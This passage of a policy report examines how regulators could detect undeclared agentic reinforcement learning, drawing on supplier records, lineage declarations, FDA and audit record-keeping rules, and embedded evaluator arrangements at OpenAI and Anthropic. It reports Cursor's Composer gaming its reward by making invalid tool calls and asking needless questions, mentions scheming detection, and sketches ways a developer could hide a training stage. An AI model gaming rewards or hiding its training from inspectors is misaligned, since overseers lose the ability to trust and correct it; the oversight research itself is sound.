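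Outsourcing also reduces the computing that appears in a developer's own accounts. If the invented developer had hired a supplier to generate the attempts in its undeclared fourth stage, about 178,000 of that stage's 311,000 chip-hours would have moved to the supplier. The remaining 133,000 are only about 3% of what the declared stages need. Cassano argues that well-optimised generation needs a third as many chips as the weight updates. If so, the supplier would use closer to 44,000 chip-hours, but the developer's accounts would still show about 133,000.

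The supplier, however, would have records of some 320 billion tokens and would probably know what they were for. Kimi K2.5 sends each token through a few of its many "experts", which are separate parts of the model. Fireworks had to tell Cursor which experts had processed each token so that the training program could use the same ones. A customer who only wanted answers would have little use for this information.

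A third company may hold a history of the weights. After every update, Cursor uploaded the differences between the old and new weights to S3, Amazon's storage service, and each generating cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the model. The differences came to a few gigabytes per update for a trillion-parameter model. Such small transfers are harder to notice than the full copies an inspector might look for, but the files are better evidence. With the starting weights and an unbroken series of files, an inspector could reconstruct every checkpoint. Updates every 5 to 15 minutes, the interval mentioned in the interview, would leave roughly 100 to 300 files a day if they were all kept.

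A supplier could both generate and score the trajectories. The buyer would then receive only finished examples and could accurately declare its own work as supervised fine-tuning. The supplier's records might be the only independent evidence of whose model generated the trajectories, which determines whether the training was imitation or something close to reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning on live users

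Some agentic training takes place in a deployed product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on its customers' sessions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours.

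Cursor's training of Composer is agentic reinforcement learning, because Composer reads files and runs commands over many steps before the user reacts. Two mistakes in the reward directly affected how the model used tools. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail the task, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

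The measured gains were small. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company reported these figures itself, without error margins. Because the model was already a capable agent, they don't show that a company could create an agent this way.

Unlike training in simulated environments, training on live users need not leave a task folder or container as evidence, because the customer's own computer serves as the environment. The important record links a user's reaction to the session that led to it and the version of the model that was running. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system of this kind for code completion. Its plug-in records "accepted=True" when the user takes a suggestion, and "accepted=False" when the user does something else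 or waits ten seconds. A file of these entries looks like ordinary product statistics, and an inspector would need to find the program that trains on them to tell the difference.

An inspector also can't tell from a method's name whether the training is agentic. Cursor also trains Tab, its code-completion model, on live feedback, and reports that the new version makes 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept them 28% more often. Tab's training is single-turn, because the model makes one suggestion and gets one reaction. Cursor could truthfully describe the training of both Tab and Composer as "reinforcement learning from user feedback" or "product improvement".

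### Stage names that say little

Developers' names for training stages rarely match the categories in a rule. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage called "Mid-Term Training" that includes synthetic agent trajectories. For the next version, the Chinese company Kuaishou trained five specialist models separately, each with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and combined them through "on-policy distillation" (*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report*, 2026). In this method, the student model makes its own attempts and learns from the probabilities that a teacher assigns to the student's tokens. As with DeepSeek's specialists, a declaration limited to the released model would leave out the reinforcement learning.

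Cursor mixed training methods within a single stage for Composer 2.5. When the model made a mistake partway through an attempt, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point and trained the model to respond as it would have with the hint, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). This resembles distillation, but Cursor combined it with a reward for the whole attempt. The term "evaluation" can also be ambiguous, because companies use the same environments for testing and training.

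### Who else has evidence

| What the declaration leaves out | Who else may have evidence | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Training by another company, before or after | The other company and any firm that hosts the model | Published weights, licence agreements, payments for use |
| Work by a supplier | The supplier and the cloud storage company | Tokens generated, weight downloads, contracts, invoices |
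| Training under another name | Customers, and the company's own product teams | Session histories, versions in use, test results |

Payment records are probably the easiest to obtain, because companies keep them for tax and accounting anyway. They can show that Cursor paid Fireworks and roughly how much computing it bought, but not how many tool calls the attempts contained.

### A definition by function

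A rule could define the training by what it does. It might cover any change to a model's weights that depends on an evaluation of multi-step attempts with tools, whoever ran the attempts and whatever the developer calls the stage. This would include Composer's training in simulated environments and on live users, and the training of the five KAT-Coder specialists, but not Tab's.

The wording would also cover training a model to imitate another company's agent if the developer kept only the agent's successful attempts. A regulator that wanted to allow this could limit the wording to attempts made by the model in training or an earlier version of it.

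Some cases would remain unclear. Cursor tests each new version on agentic tasks and releases it only if the results are good, so the results affect which weights customers get without changing the weights. Counting this as training would bring nearly all pre-release testing under the rule, so it seems better to exclude it. Companies would still need legal advice on many such questions, which small companies would find hardest to afford.

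A regulator could look at changes in the model instead. For the EU, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) discusses measuring differences in capabilities or answers directly, or using proxies such as the computing and data that went into the modification. The size of a directly measured change depends heavily on the test and the harness, as Composer 2 shows. On Cursor's own benchmark, the score rose from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair, it rose from 65.1% to 73.7% when Cursor ran both models, but Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi in its own setup. A large change is still a good reason to ask what training caused it.

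### A declaration that follows the model

In a lineage declaration, each company would give the cryptographic fingerprints of the weights it received and the weights it released, and describe the training it did in between. Composer 2's lineage would have one entry from Moonshot and one from Cursor. KAT-Coder-V2's lineage would also have to include the five specialists.

This seems the least burdensome of the remedies, since each company describes only work it did itself. It would also have identified Kimi as the base model, which Cursor's launch post left out. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may have stayed silent because its valuation rested on being a research company and because Kimi is Chinese. Those are understandable reasons for leaving a base model out of an advertisement, but they are much weaker when the disclosure is to a regulator bound to secrecy.

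At one version every five hours, Cursor could release more than 1,700 versions a year, which would make it impractical to declare each one. It would make more sense to declare the process once, keep a log of fingerprints, and file again when the rewards, tools or length of attempts change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the European regulatory think tank CERRE, similarly argues that those who carry out the Act must account for a system's whole lifecycle, because modifications can bring new duties.

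A lineage will also be incomplete if the original developer is anonymous or based in a country without the rule, because the company that uses the model can't supply the missing history. The regulator could ban such models, which would exclude many open ones, or accept "unknown" as an entry and require extra testing. Testing seems the better option, although it can't show how the model was trained.

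### Duties on suppliers and open-weight developers

Regulators could require suppliers to record their customers, the weights they run and the number of attempts they generate, and to give these records to an inspector on request. This would work best for large hosting companies, which already need much of the information for billing. It would burden environment vendors more, since most are small, so the duty should start above some volume of business. The duty also wouldn't cover work that a developer does itself. Cassano says Cursor's alternative to Fireworks was to build its own system for running the model, and a costly duty on suppliers would make building in-house more attractive.

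The hardest question is what to ask of developers who publish their weights. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that companies that modify models can make rules on the original developers ineffective. It adds that regulating these companies directly may be impractical and stifle innovation, because they are so numerous and varied. According to the paper, original developers will probably have to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting what others may change.

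A duty to prevent agentic training could be very heavy for developers who publish open weights. A licence can forbid such training, but the developer can't stop it once people have downloaded the weights. Complying would in practice mean not publishing capable models. That would take away the base models that smaller companies rely on and the public copies that let outsiders check a model's lineage.

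A duty to publish a declaration and a fingerprint with each release would be far less burdensome, particularly for a developer like Moonshot that already writes technical reports. It shouldn't require the developer to keep track of everyone who downloads the model. Whoever trains the model further should declare that training, because they know what it involved.

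## Record-keeping rules from drug manufacturing and financial auditing

A lineage declaration depends on the records behind it, most of which the declaring company keeps itself. Drug manufacturers and listed companies have been in the same position for decades, and their inspectors have seen many false and missing records. The rules that grew out of this experience make it harder, though not impossible, to hide an event, because a cheat has to remove it from several records that different people control.

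### The ALCOA principles

The main US guidance on drug makers' test records is *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice. The FDA asks for data that are attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate (ALCOA). Regulators later extended the list to ALCOA+, which usually adds complete, consistent, enduring and available.

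| Principle | In a drug laboratory | On a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Analysts log in under their own names | No shared accounts on the cluster; a job that an AI agent starts carries the name of the person responsible for the agent |
| Legible | Results have units and a readable format | Another engineer can interpret the settings and open the files |
| Contemporaneous | The analyst records a weight while weighing | The scheduler records a job as it starts |
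| Original | The laboratory keeps the instrument's own file | The developer keeps the rollouts as well as the curves it drew from them |
| Accurate | A second person checks the result | An inspector can recalculate the declared figures |
| Complete | Failed and aborted tests stay in the record | Crashed and abandoned runs stay in the record |
| Consistent | Dates and times agree across records | The scheduler, storage and network use the same clock |
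| Enduring and available | Records last for the required period | Records outlive the project, and an inspector can get them quickly |

FDA requires the original electronic file from some instruments, rather than a printout, partly because the printout may leave out the part of the measurement where a contaminant would appear. A chart of average tool calls could hide the invented developer's agentic attempts in the same way.

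### Part 11 and Annex 11

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), governs electronic records in drug manufacturing. It requires an audit trail, a secure, time-stamped record that a computer makes whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an entry. Changes must not obscure what was there before, and the company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record itself. Where appropriate, the software must also enforce the order of steps. On a cluster, the scheduler could similarly block a job until someone registers it.

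Part 11 applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require, and to those that companies submit to the agency under US drug and public health law. FDA uses its discretion to enforce some provisions less strictly, including those on audit trails, according to *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a guide by the software company IntuitionLabs. The separate manufacturing rules that require complete test data still apply in full.

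The European counterpart, Annex 11 of the EU's manufacturing guide, dates from 2011 and is under revision. The July 2025 draft of *Annex 11*, from the EU and PIC/S, an international group of drug inspectorates, treats any shared account that can change data or settings as a violation of data integrity. Staff must not be able to switch off or edit alarm logs. A company that hires a service provider remains fully responsible for the work and must be able to produce the evidence from its own premises. A rule like this would have obliged Cursor to obtain Fireworks AI's records of the attempts Fireworks generated for Composer 2.

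The revision is running late. The public consultation ended in October 2025, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025), and *EMA Plans for the next three Years* gave the first quarter of 2026 as the date for a final text. The European Medicines Agency now aims for the last quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*, and PIC/S had not announced adoption by autumn. The EU has gone further for veterinary medicines. Its rules on computerised systems and data integrity for manufacturers have been binding law instead of guidance since 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

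### Tests that never reached the record

In October 2025, FDA inspected Ava Inc., a drug manufacturer in Illinois. FDA's warning letter, *Ava Inc* (2026), describes analysts who tested real samples but left some results out of the record.

In one case, an analyst measured the content of a skin treatment with a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a sample into its components and measures each one. The first run, which the laboratory called a trial injection, gave a result above the permitted range. After a second trial injection, the analyst repeated the test and got a result within the range. Ava reported that result and neither reported nor investigated the failures. The laboratory notebook did not record how the analyst had prepared the failing samples.

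The inspectors found the missing tests in several places:

- Charts of the trial injections were still on the instruments' computers, under the sample positions that analysts used for trials.
- For another instrument, a system activity log covering two years listed the times it had run a sample from a trial position.
- The recycle bin of a laboratory computer contained deleted test sequences.
- The audit trail of a third instrument was empty for 23 to 30 September 2025, but its daily usage log listed drug tests during that period.

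The last of these could have an innocent explanation, since an analyst said the instrument often crashed. The trial injections are harder to excuse. Ava said they only verified the equipment's condition, and it blamed the operator for not recording them. But the company's written procedure for the gas chromatograph required a trial injection and described it as "only for information purposes". FDA replied that a laboratory must keep and review all data from product samples, and asked for an independent review of five years of trial injections.

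The hypothetical AI developer could use the same excuse, calling its hidden fourth stage an infrastructure test or one of the experiments that the EU's guidelines exclude from a model's total compute. FDA's answer works here too. A run that changes a model's weights belongs in the record, whatever the developer calls it.

Other cases involved similar comparisons. At Zhejiang Hisoar Pharmaceutical, an analyst deleted two test runs and renamed the later files to close the gap. FDA's investigator discovered this by comparing the file names with data that the instrument's software had stored separately. At another Chinese company, Zhejiang Hisun, staff had deleted 17 of 61 injections from a reported sequence, and the investigator found them in a backup folder, according to the professional society RAPS. Ofni Systems reproduces a letter about a company that said it had stopped making an ingredient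 in September 2015, but its instruments had logged tests on batches of the ingredient that November.

These are the cases inspectors solved, so they don't show how many companies cheat successfully. Several of the cheats were also careless. A company that knows what inspectors look for may hide its cheating better. RAPS reports that the drug maker Wockhardt deleted all its trial injection data at one factory after FDA found problems at another.

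### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the managers of listed companies to report each year on whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. Internal controls are routines such as having one person approve a payment and another make it. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify the accounts, and wilfully making a false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation also carries up to 20 years. Auditors must keep their working papers for seven years.

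Under a similar law, a named executive of an AI company would certify each year that its list of training runs was complete, and would report on the controls meant to keep it complete. Having to sign would give the executive a strong reason to ask what the research teams had been running. An auditor's copies of job lists and checkpoint fingerprints would survive if the developer deleted its own.

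The Act also tries to keep auditors independent. They can't sell bookkeeping or most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the lead partner must hand over the audit after five years. A committee of outside directors, not management, hires the auditor, though the company still pays. Most work on AI falls well short of this standard of independence. OpenAI, for example, set the limits of the outside investigation into its July incident.

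### Sampling by size

Auditors don't check every entry. They set a materiality level, meaning the size of error that could change an investor's decision, and often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit. In one common method, every dollar in the accounts has the same chance of selection, so large entries are more likely to come up. If the auditor expects no errors and wants a 95% chance of catching a material one, the sample size is roughly

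$$n \approx \frac{3B}{M}$$

where $B$ is the total in the accounts and $M$ is the materiality level. The 3 comes from the same calculation as in the search for hidden trajectories.

An inspector could sample chip-hours instead of dollars. The invented developer uses 35 million chip-hours a year. If the inspector set materiality at 5% of that total, or 1.75 million, they would check 60 chip-hours and have only a 41% chance of including one from the hidden stage. To raise that chance to 95%, the inspector would set materiality at the size of the stage, 311,000 chip-hours, and check about 340. That is still a small sample. Recognising the stage is harder, because the developer may have a plausible false label ready for each hour.

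The list the inspector samples from also matters. To test whether recorded sales are real (soundness), auditors pick sales from the accounts and look for the delivery notes. To test whether the accounts leave anything out (completeness), they pick delivery notes and look for the sales in the accounts. An inspector who picks jobs from the developer's list can test only soundness. To test completeness, the inspector should pick a chip and an hour from an inventory of the installed chips and ask which job was running on that chip at the time.

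Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned in 1999 that a small misstatement can be material if, for example, it conceals an unlawful transaction. By the same reasoning, under a ban on agentic reinforcement learning, an undeclared agentic stage would be material however little computing it used.

### Wirecard and the missing €1.9 billion

Auditors trust evidence more when it comes from outside the company. To check a bank balance, they write to the bank, and the bank replies to them directly. The failure of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows the risk of letting someone connected with the company relay information between the bank and the auditor.

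Wirecard said that partner companies handled much of its business in Asia and that its share of the proceeds sat in bank accounts controlled by a trustee. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that from 2016 to 2018 the auditor, EY, had not checked directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of this money. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. By 2020, the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines. Both said that Wirecard wasn't their client and that the documents were false. Wirecard then admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably didn't exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

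EY said it had been the target of an elaborate fraud, which is true but only a partial defence, since confirmations are meant to catch companies that lie. Writing to the bank might not have been enough either, because employees at the Philippine banks had apparently helped produce some of the false documents. An auditor should therefore find the bank's official address itself rather than use a contact the company suggests.

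For a training run, the cloud provider plays the role of the bank. It would tell the inspector how many chips the developer rented and for how many hours, without the reply passing through the developer. Some providers are not fully independent of their customers. Amazon and Google, for example, both rent computing to Anthropic and have invested in it. If a developer owns its data centres, the inspector would have to ask the chip seller how many chips it delivered and the electricity company how much power it supplied. These confirmations would not show what the chips were used for, just as a bank letter shows how much money is in an account but not how the company earned it.

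### Applying the rules to a training run

The audit trail needs the most care. In a laboratory that FDA (2021) inspected, the people who ran the tests could also switch off the audit trails, and RAPS describes a testing company that switched its own on only just before an inspection. At Zhejiang Hisun, someone had disabled the audit trail and staff had deleted the test results. According to FDA's *Zhejiang Hisun Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2015), the company then turned the audit trail back on, repeated the tests and sent FDA only the new results. On a cluster, the researchers who train models shouldn't have administrator rights over the log. The developer could also link the entries:

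$$e_i = H(e_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, $H$ is a hash function and $e_i$ is the fingerprint stored with that record. Each fingerprint depends on all the earlier records. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day, the developer can't later delete a record and renumber the rest, as the analyst at Hisoar did, without causing a mismatch. Fingerprints don't help with events that the log never recorded, so the software should add an entry every minute even when nothing happens, to make a week without entries stand out.

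Registering jobs before they start would prevent some events from going unrecorded. The FDA suggests issuing numbered blank forms and accounting for every number afterwards. A scheduler could similarly number each job and require researchers to enter the starting weights, the purpose and the tools the model can use. Researchers start many small experiments, so a regulator might exempt jobs below, say, 1,000 chip-hours. The hypothetical developer could then split its hidden stage into a little over 300 exempt jobs. The limit should therefore apply to the total chip-hours of all jobs that build on one another's weights.

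Rollouts are small enough to keep, even from failed runs, which developers would probably object most to keeping because of the storage. At four bytes per token, all 320 billion tokens of the hidden stage take up about 1.3 terabytes, less than seven checkpoints of the same model. Keeping all 1,000 checkpoints would take 200 terabytes, so a sensible rule would require developers to keep every rollout, the fingerprint of every checkpoint and only some of the checkpoints themselves.

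### Where the comparison breaks down

Accountants can express nearly everything a company owns and owes in money. They also enter each transaction twice, so an omission on one side leaves the accounts out of balance. Training has no agreed unit of account. The invented developer's hidden stage amounts to about 4% of the declared operations, 7% of the declared chip-hours and 71% of all reinforcement learning tokens. An auditor who applied a 5% threshold would ignore the stage if they measured operations, but treat it as a serious omission if they measured chip-hours or reinforcement learning tokens.

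There is also no settled standard for what a training record contains. Part 11 works because other rules already require drug makers to keep specific records, such as the complete data from every test. An inspector who asked several AI developers for the complete record of a training run would get a different set of files from each. A regulator would first have to list the required records, and revise the list as training methods change.

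A drug inspector can also have an independent laboratory check whether a tablet contains what the label claims. Nobody can yet tell from testing a finished model whether its reinforcement learning was multi-step, so a false training record would be more likely to go unnoticed than a false drug record.

Trained inspectors may be the scarcest resource. FDA and the large audit firms have spent decades teaching staff where to find missing records, but few people can do this for a training cluster. Experienced drug inspectors could help with interviews and comparing records, but they would need to work with engineers who can recognise a weight update in a log.

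## Inspection in practice and the protection of trade secrets

A few outside researchers began to gain experience with such inspections in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic let them examine internal code, training data and computing records. The companies set the terms, mainly to protect trade secrets, and no outsider seems to have published a finding on whether a particular run included multi-step rewards. An inspector could publish a yes-or-no answer without revealing anything else, but the evidence behind it can include much of what a rival would like to know.

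### Apollo Research's proposal

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine both the finished model and how its developer trained it after pre-training. The aim is to detect scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers don't want and hides its intentions or abilities from them. A model might show signs of scheming partway through training but learn to hide them by the end. Parts of the proposal would also help enforce a ban on agents, although that is not its purpose.

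| Assessment | What the outsider examines | Use under a ban on agentic reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | The behaviour of copies saved during training | Can show when a model got better with tools, but not which training caused it |
| Data inspections | Fine-tuning examples, environments, reward models and rollouts | Can establish a violation |
| Process reviews | The developer's record of problems it saw and changes it made | Can reveal environments that the developer added or replaced partway |

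Data inspections apply best here. Apollo Research points out that an assessor can't interpret rollouts without knowing the training objective, settings such as the number of attempts per task, and whether the developer discards bad attempts or gives them a low reward. An inspector needs the same information to distinguish fine-tuning on filtered successes from ordinary reinforcement learning.

The proposal would let developers start by running an outsider's tests on their own checkpoints and sending back the results. That is reasonable for a cooperative developer, but a developer with something to hide could run the tests on different checkpoints. Apollo Research also suggests practising on an old run, or on the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Inspectors could learn a lot from such exercises, but to establish compliance they would have to choose which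 part of the training run to examine themselves, from a complete list of stages.

Apollo Research divides a developer's secrets into two kinds. "Diffuse" secrets, such as rollouts, are valuable only in bulk, because a rival would need many of them to copy the model. "Concentrated" secrets, such as a detail of the algorithm or the source of the training tasks, fit in a few sentences.

A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much can leave. The invented developer's hidden rollouts take up about 1.3 terabytes, which an inspector limited to 10 megabytes a day would need about 350 years to copy. The limit would not stop the inspector from remembering which vendor sold the environments. Secrets that are small enough to remember are usually protected by a confidentiality agreement, and Apollo Research notes that financial auditors and chip factories with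 competing customers already work under such agreements.

The assessments could run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release. Apollo Research has an interest in the idea because it plans to carry out the assessments itself. However, it doubts that they would save developers money, even though claiming so would have made them easier to sell.

### Who has seen what

Outside reviews used to rely mainly on what a company chose to tell the reviewer. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

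OpenAI tried a closer arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study the system that monitors its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them and kept their devices on its premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

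METR got closer to the training process at Anthropic, where it spent 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary, also lists figures for reinforcement learning and for the training compute in each area. An inspector could check a declared recipe much more closely with figures like these than with a single total, though METR was studying a different question.

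METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers saw far less than METR did. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up their own development, but acknowledged that leaving them out made METR's assessment harder to check. A regulator could accept such redactions because its own inspectors would have seen the evidence, but everyone else would have to trust the inspectors.

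By then both companies had promised more. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators should be able to follow a model through training, see how the company makes decisions about it, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

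In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block METR's reports and can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can then say what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. These terms would suit an inspector, since a finding about multi-step rewards needn't mention the architecture.

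OpenAI followed on 16 November by announcing agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions during training, much as it proposed in July. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

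METR could probably use a random sample of rollouts to tell within a day whether the run included multi-step tasks. This would be an easy test, because OpenAI sells agents and has no reason to deny training them. Nobody seems to have inspected a developer that had a reason to deny it. By late November, no report seemed to have been published under either company's new terms.

### Criticism of the terms

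Researchers quickly objected that OpenAI had offered less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. This would seriously hamper an inspector looking for undeclared training, since engineers are likely to discuss undeclared jobs there. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

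Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Under METR's own standard, from October, outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including the training code. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and most of the assessors, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair, because although access to rollouts is valuable, a developer that decides which run, records and staff an outsider sees can still hide a training stage.

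Evaluators are often short of time as well. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary.

Critics also question the evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly to evaluate its models, and Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with leading AI companies. METR takes no money from AI companies, but acknowledges that free use of their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

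Still, evaluators do publish unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact a third review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but METR published it without redactions. A veto is worrying even if a company rarely uses it, because outsiders might never hear of a blocked review.

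### Answering one question without revealing the rest

An inspector who wants to know only whether a run included multi-step rewards has to check whether attempts with several tool exchanges earned scores and whether those scores changed the weights. Developers could protect their other secrets in several ways.

| Protection | What it hides | What it costs the inspector | Could it answer the question? |
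|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the developer's machines | Bulk data, from everyone outside | Privacy, since the developer can watch the searches | Yes, with access to rollouts and training code |
| Graders sent to the data | The examples | Context and control | Yes, if the developer runs them on all the data |
| Redacted process logs | Names, settings and methods | Anything the developer left out | Only as a lead |
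| Clean team | Everything, from all but a few people | Staff, and their freedom to change jobs | Yes |
| Managed access | Whatever the developer covers | Anything under the cover | Yes, if turns and rewards stay visible |
| Secure hardware | Data and code | Reliance on the chip and its maker | In principle, if it also records tool calls |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Data, code and weights | Years of waiting | Not yet |

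In the second method, described by Apollo Research, the assessor writes instructions for a grading model, and the developer runs the grader on its data and returns only the scores. A short program that counts tool exchanges before each reward might be enough to detect multi-step rewards.

The hypothetical developer generated 32 million single-turn rollouts and 3.2 million multi-step ones. A grader that flagged every multi-step rollout and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the single-turn ones would flag about 9% of the total. If the developer falsely reported that the grader had flagged only 0.1% of the total, the inspector could expose this by reading 100 rollouts chosen at random. The chance that all 100 would be single-turn is about 1 in 14,000. But if the developer left the fourth stage out of the files, neither the grader nor the random sample would reveal the multi-step rollouts.

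Redacted logs can work if the developer and the inspector agree on what stays visible. A developer could black out the name of an environment and its vendor but leave the entries for tools, the maximum number of turns and the timing of the reward. Without those entries, the log would be useless for detecting agentic reinforcement learning.

When two companies that still compete plan to merge, they can let a "clean team" of a few people, often outside advisers, see both sides' prices and customers. The team reports only its conclusions. An inspectorate could likewise let three people see a full recipe and bar them from joining a rival developer for a time. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also provide for cool-off periods, and Apollo Research already limits sensitive information to as few people as practical. But a long bar on changing jobs would be expensive for the inspectors. Andersson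 Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare the $80,000 to $130,000 that international arms inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for managed access. If one state accuses another of a violation, inspectors can visit at short notice, but the inspected state may cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hides isn't a violation.

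A training inspector could work under a similar restriction. Software would display each rollout as a sequence, such as "model, tool, model, tool, reward 1", with the text blanked out, so the inspector could count the turns without reading the tasks. The developer might mislabel a tool's output as the model's own words, so the inspector should be able to uncover a few passages at random. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that AI inspectors would often have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present. A rule about multi-step rewards avoids part of this difficulty, because inspectors would also be checking whether something is present.

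Secure hardware could run a grader and sign the result, so the inspector wouldn't have to trust the developer's count. The hardware would still miss tool calls made on ordinary processors it doesn't monitor. Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal the least, if researchers can make them work for agentic training.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees can tell an inspector about training missing from the records the developer hands over. An inspector could separately interview the engineer who builds environments, the cluster's administrator and the person who pays for cloud containers, ask each which tools a model used in March, and compare their answers.

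OpenAI's terms make such conversations difficult. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo Research may talk to, though NPR reports that the assessors can ask to speak to more people. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. A company's list may not be enough, as the July incident shows. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board, so they would have had no particular reason to list the team that had noticed the messages.

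Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Requiring confirmation is a sensible precaution against rumours, but a legal inspector should be free to follow up a tip without telling the company who gave it.

A large hidden stage needs many people to keep quiet. If $n$ people know about it and each independently has a probability $p$ of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

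$$P(\text{report}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 20 people has a 5% probability of reporting an undeclared job, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one reports it is 64%. The true figure could be much lower, because colleagues share an employer, the same fears and often a financial stake in the company. They may also not realise that a job is undeclared. Legal protection would help, but existing law is narrow. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if their work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents, which might exclude an engineer who builds environments.

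### Human inspectors or technical proof

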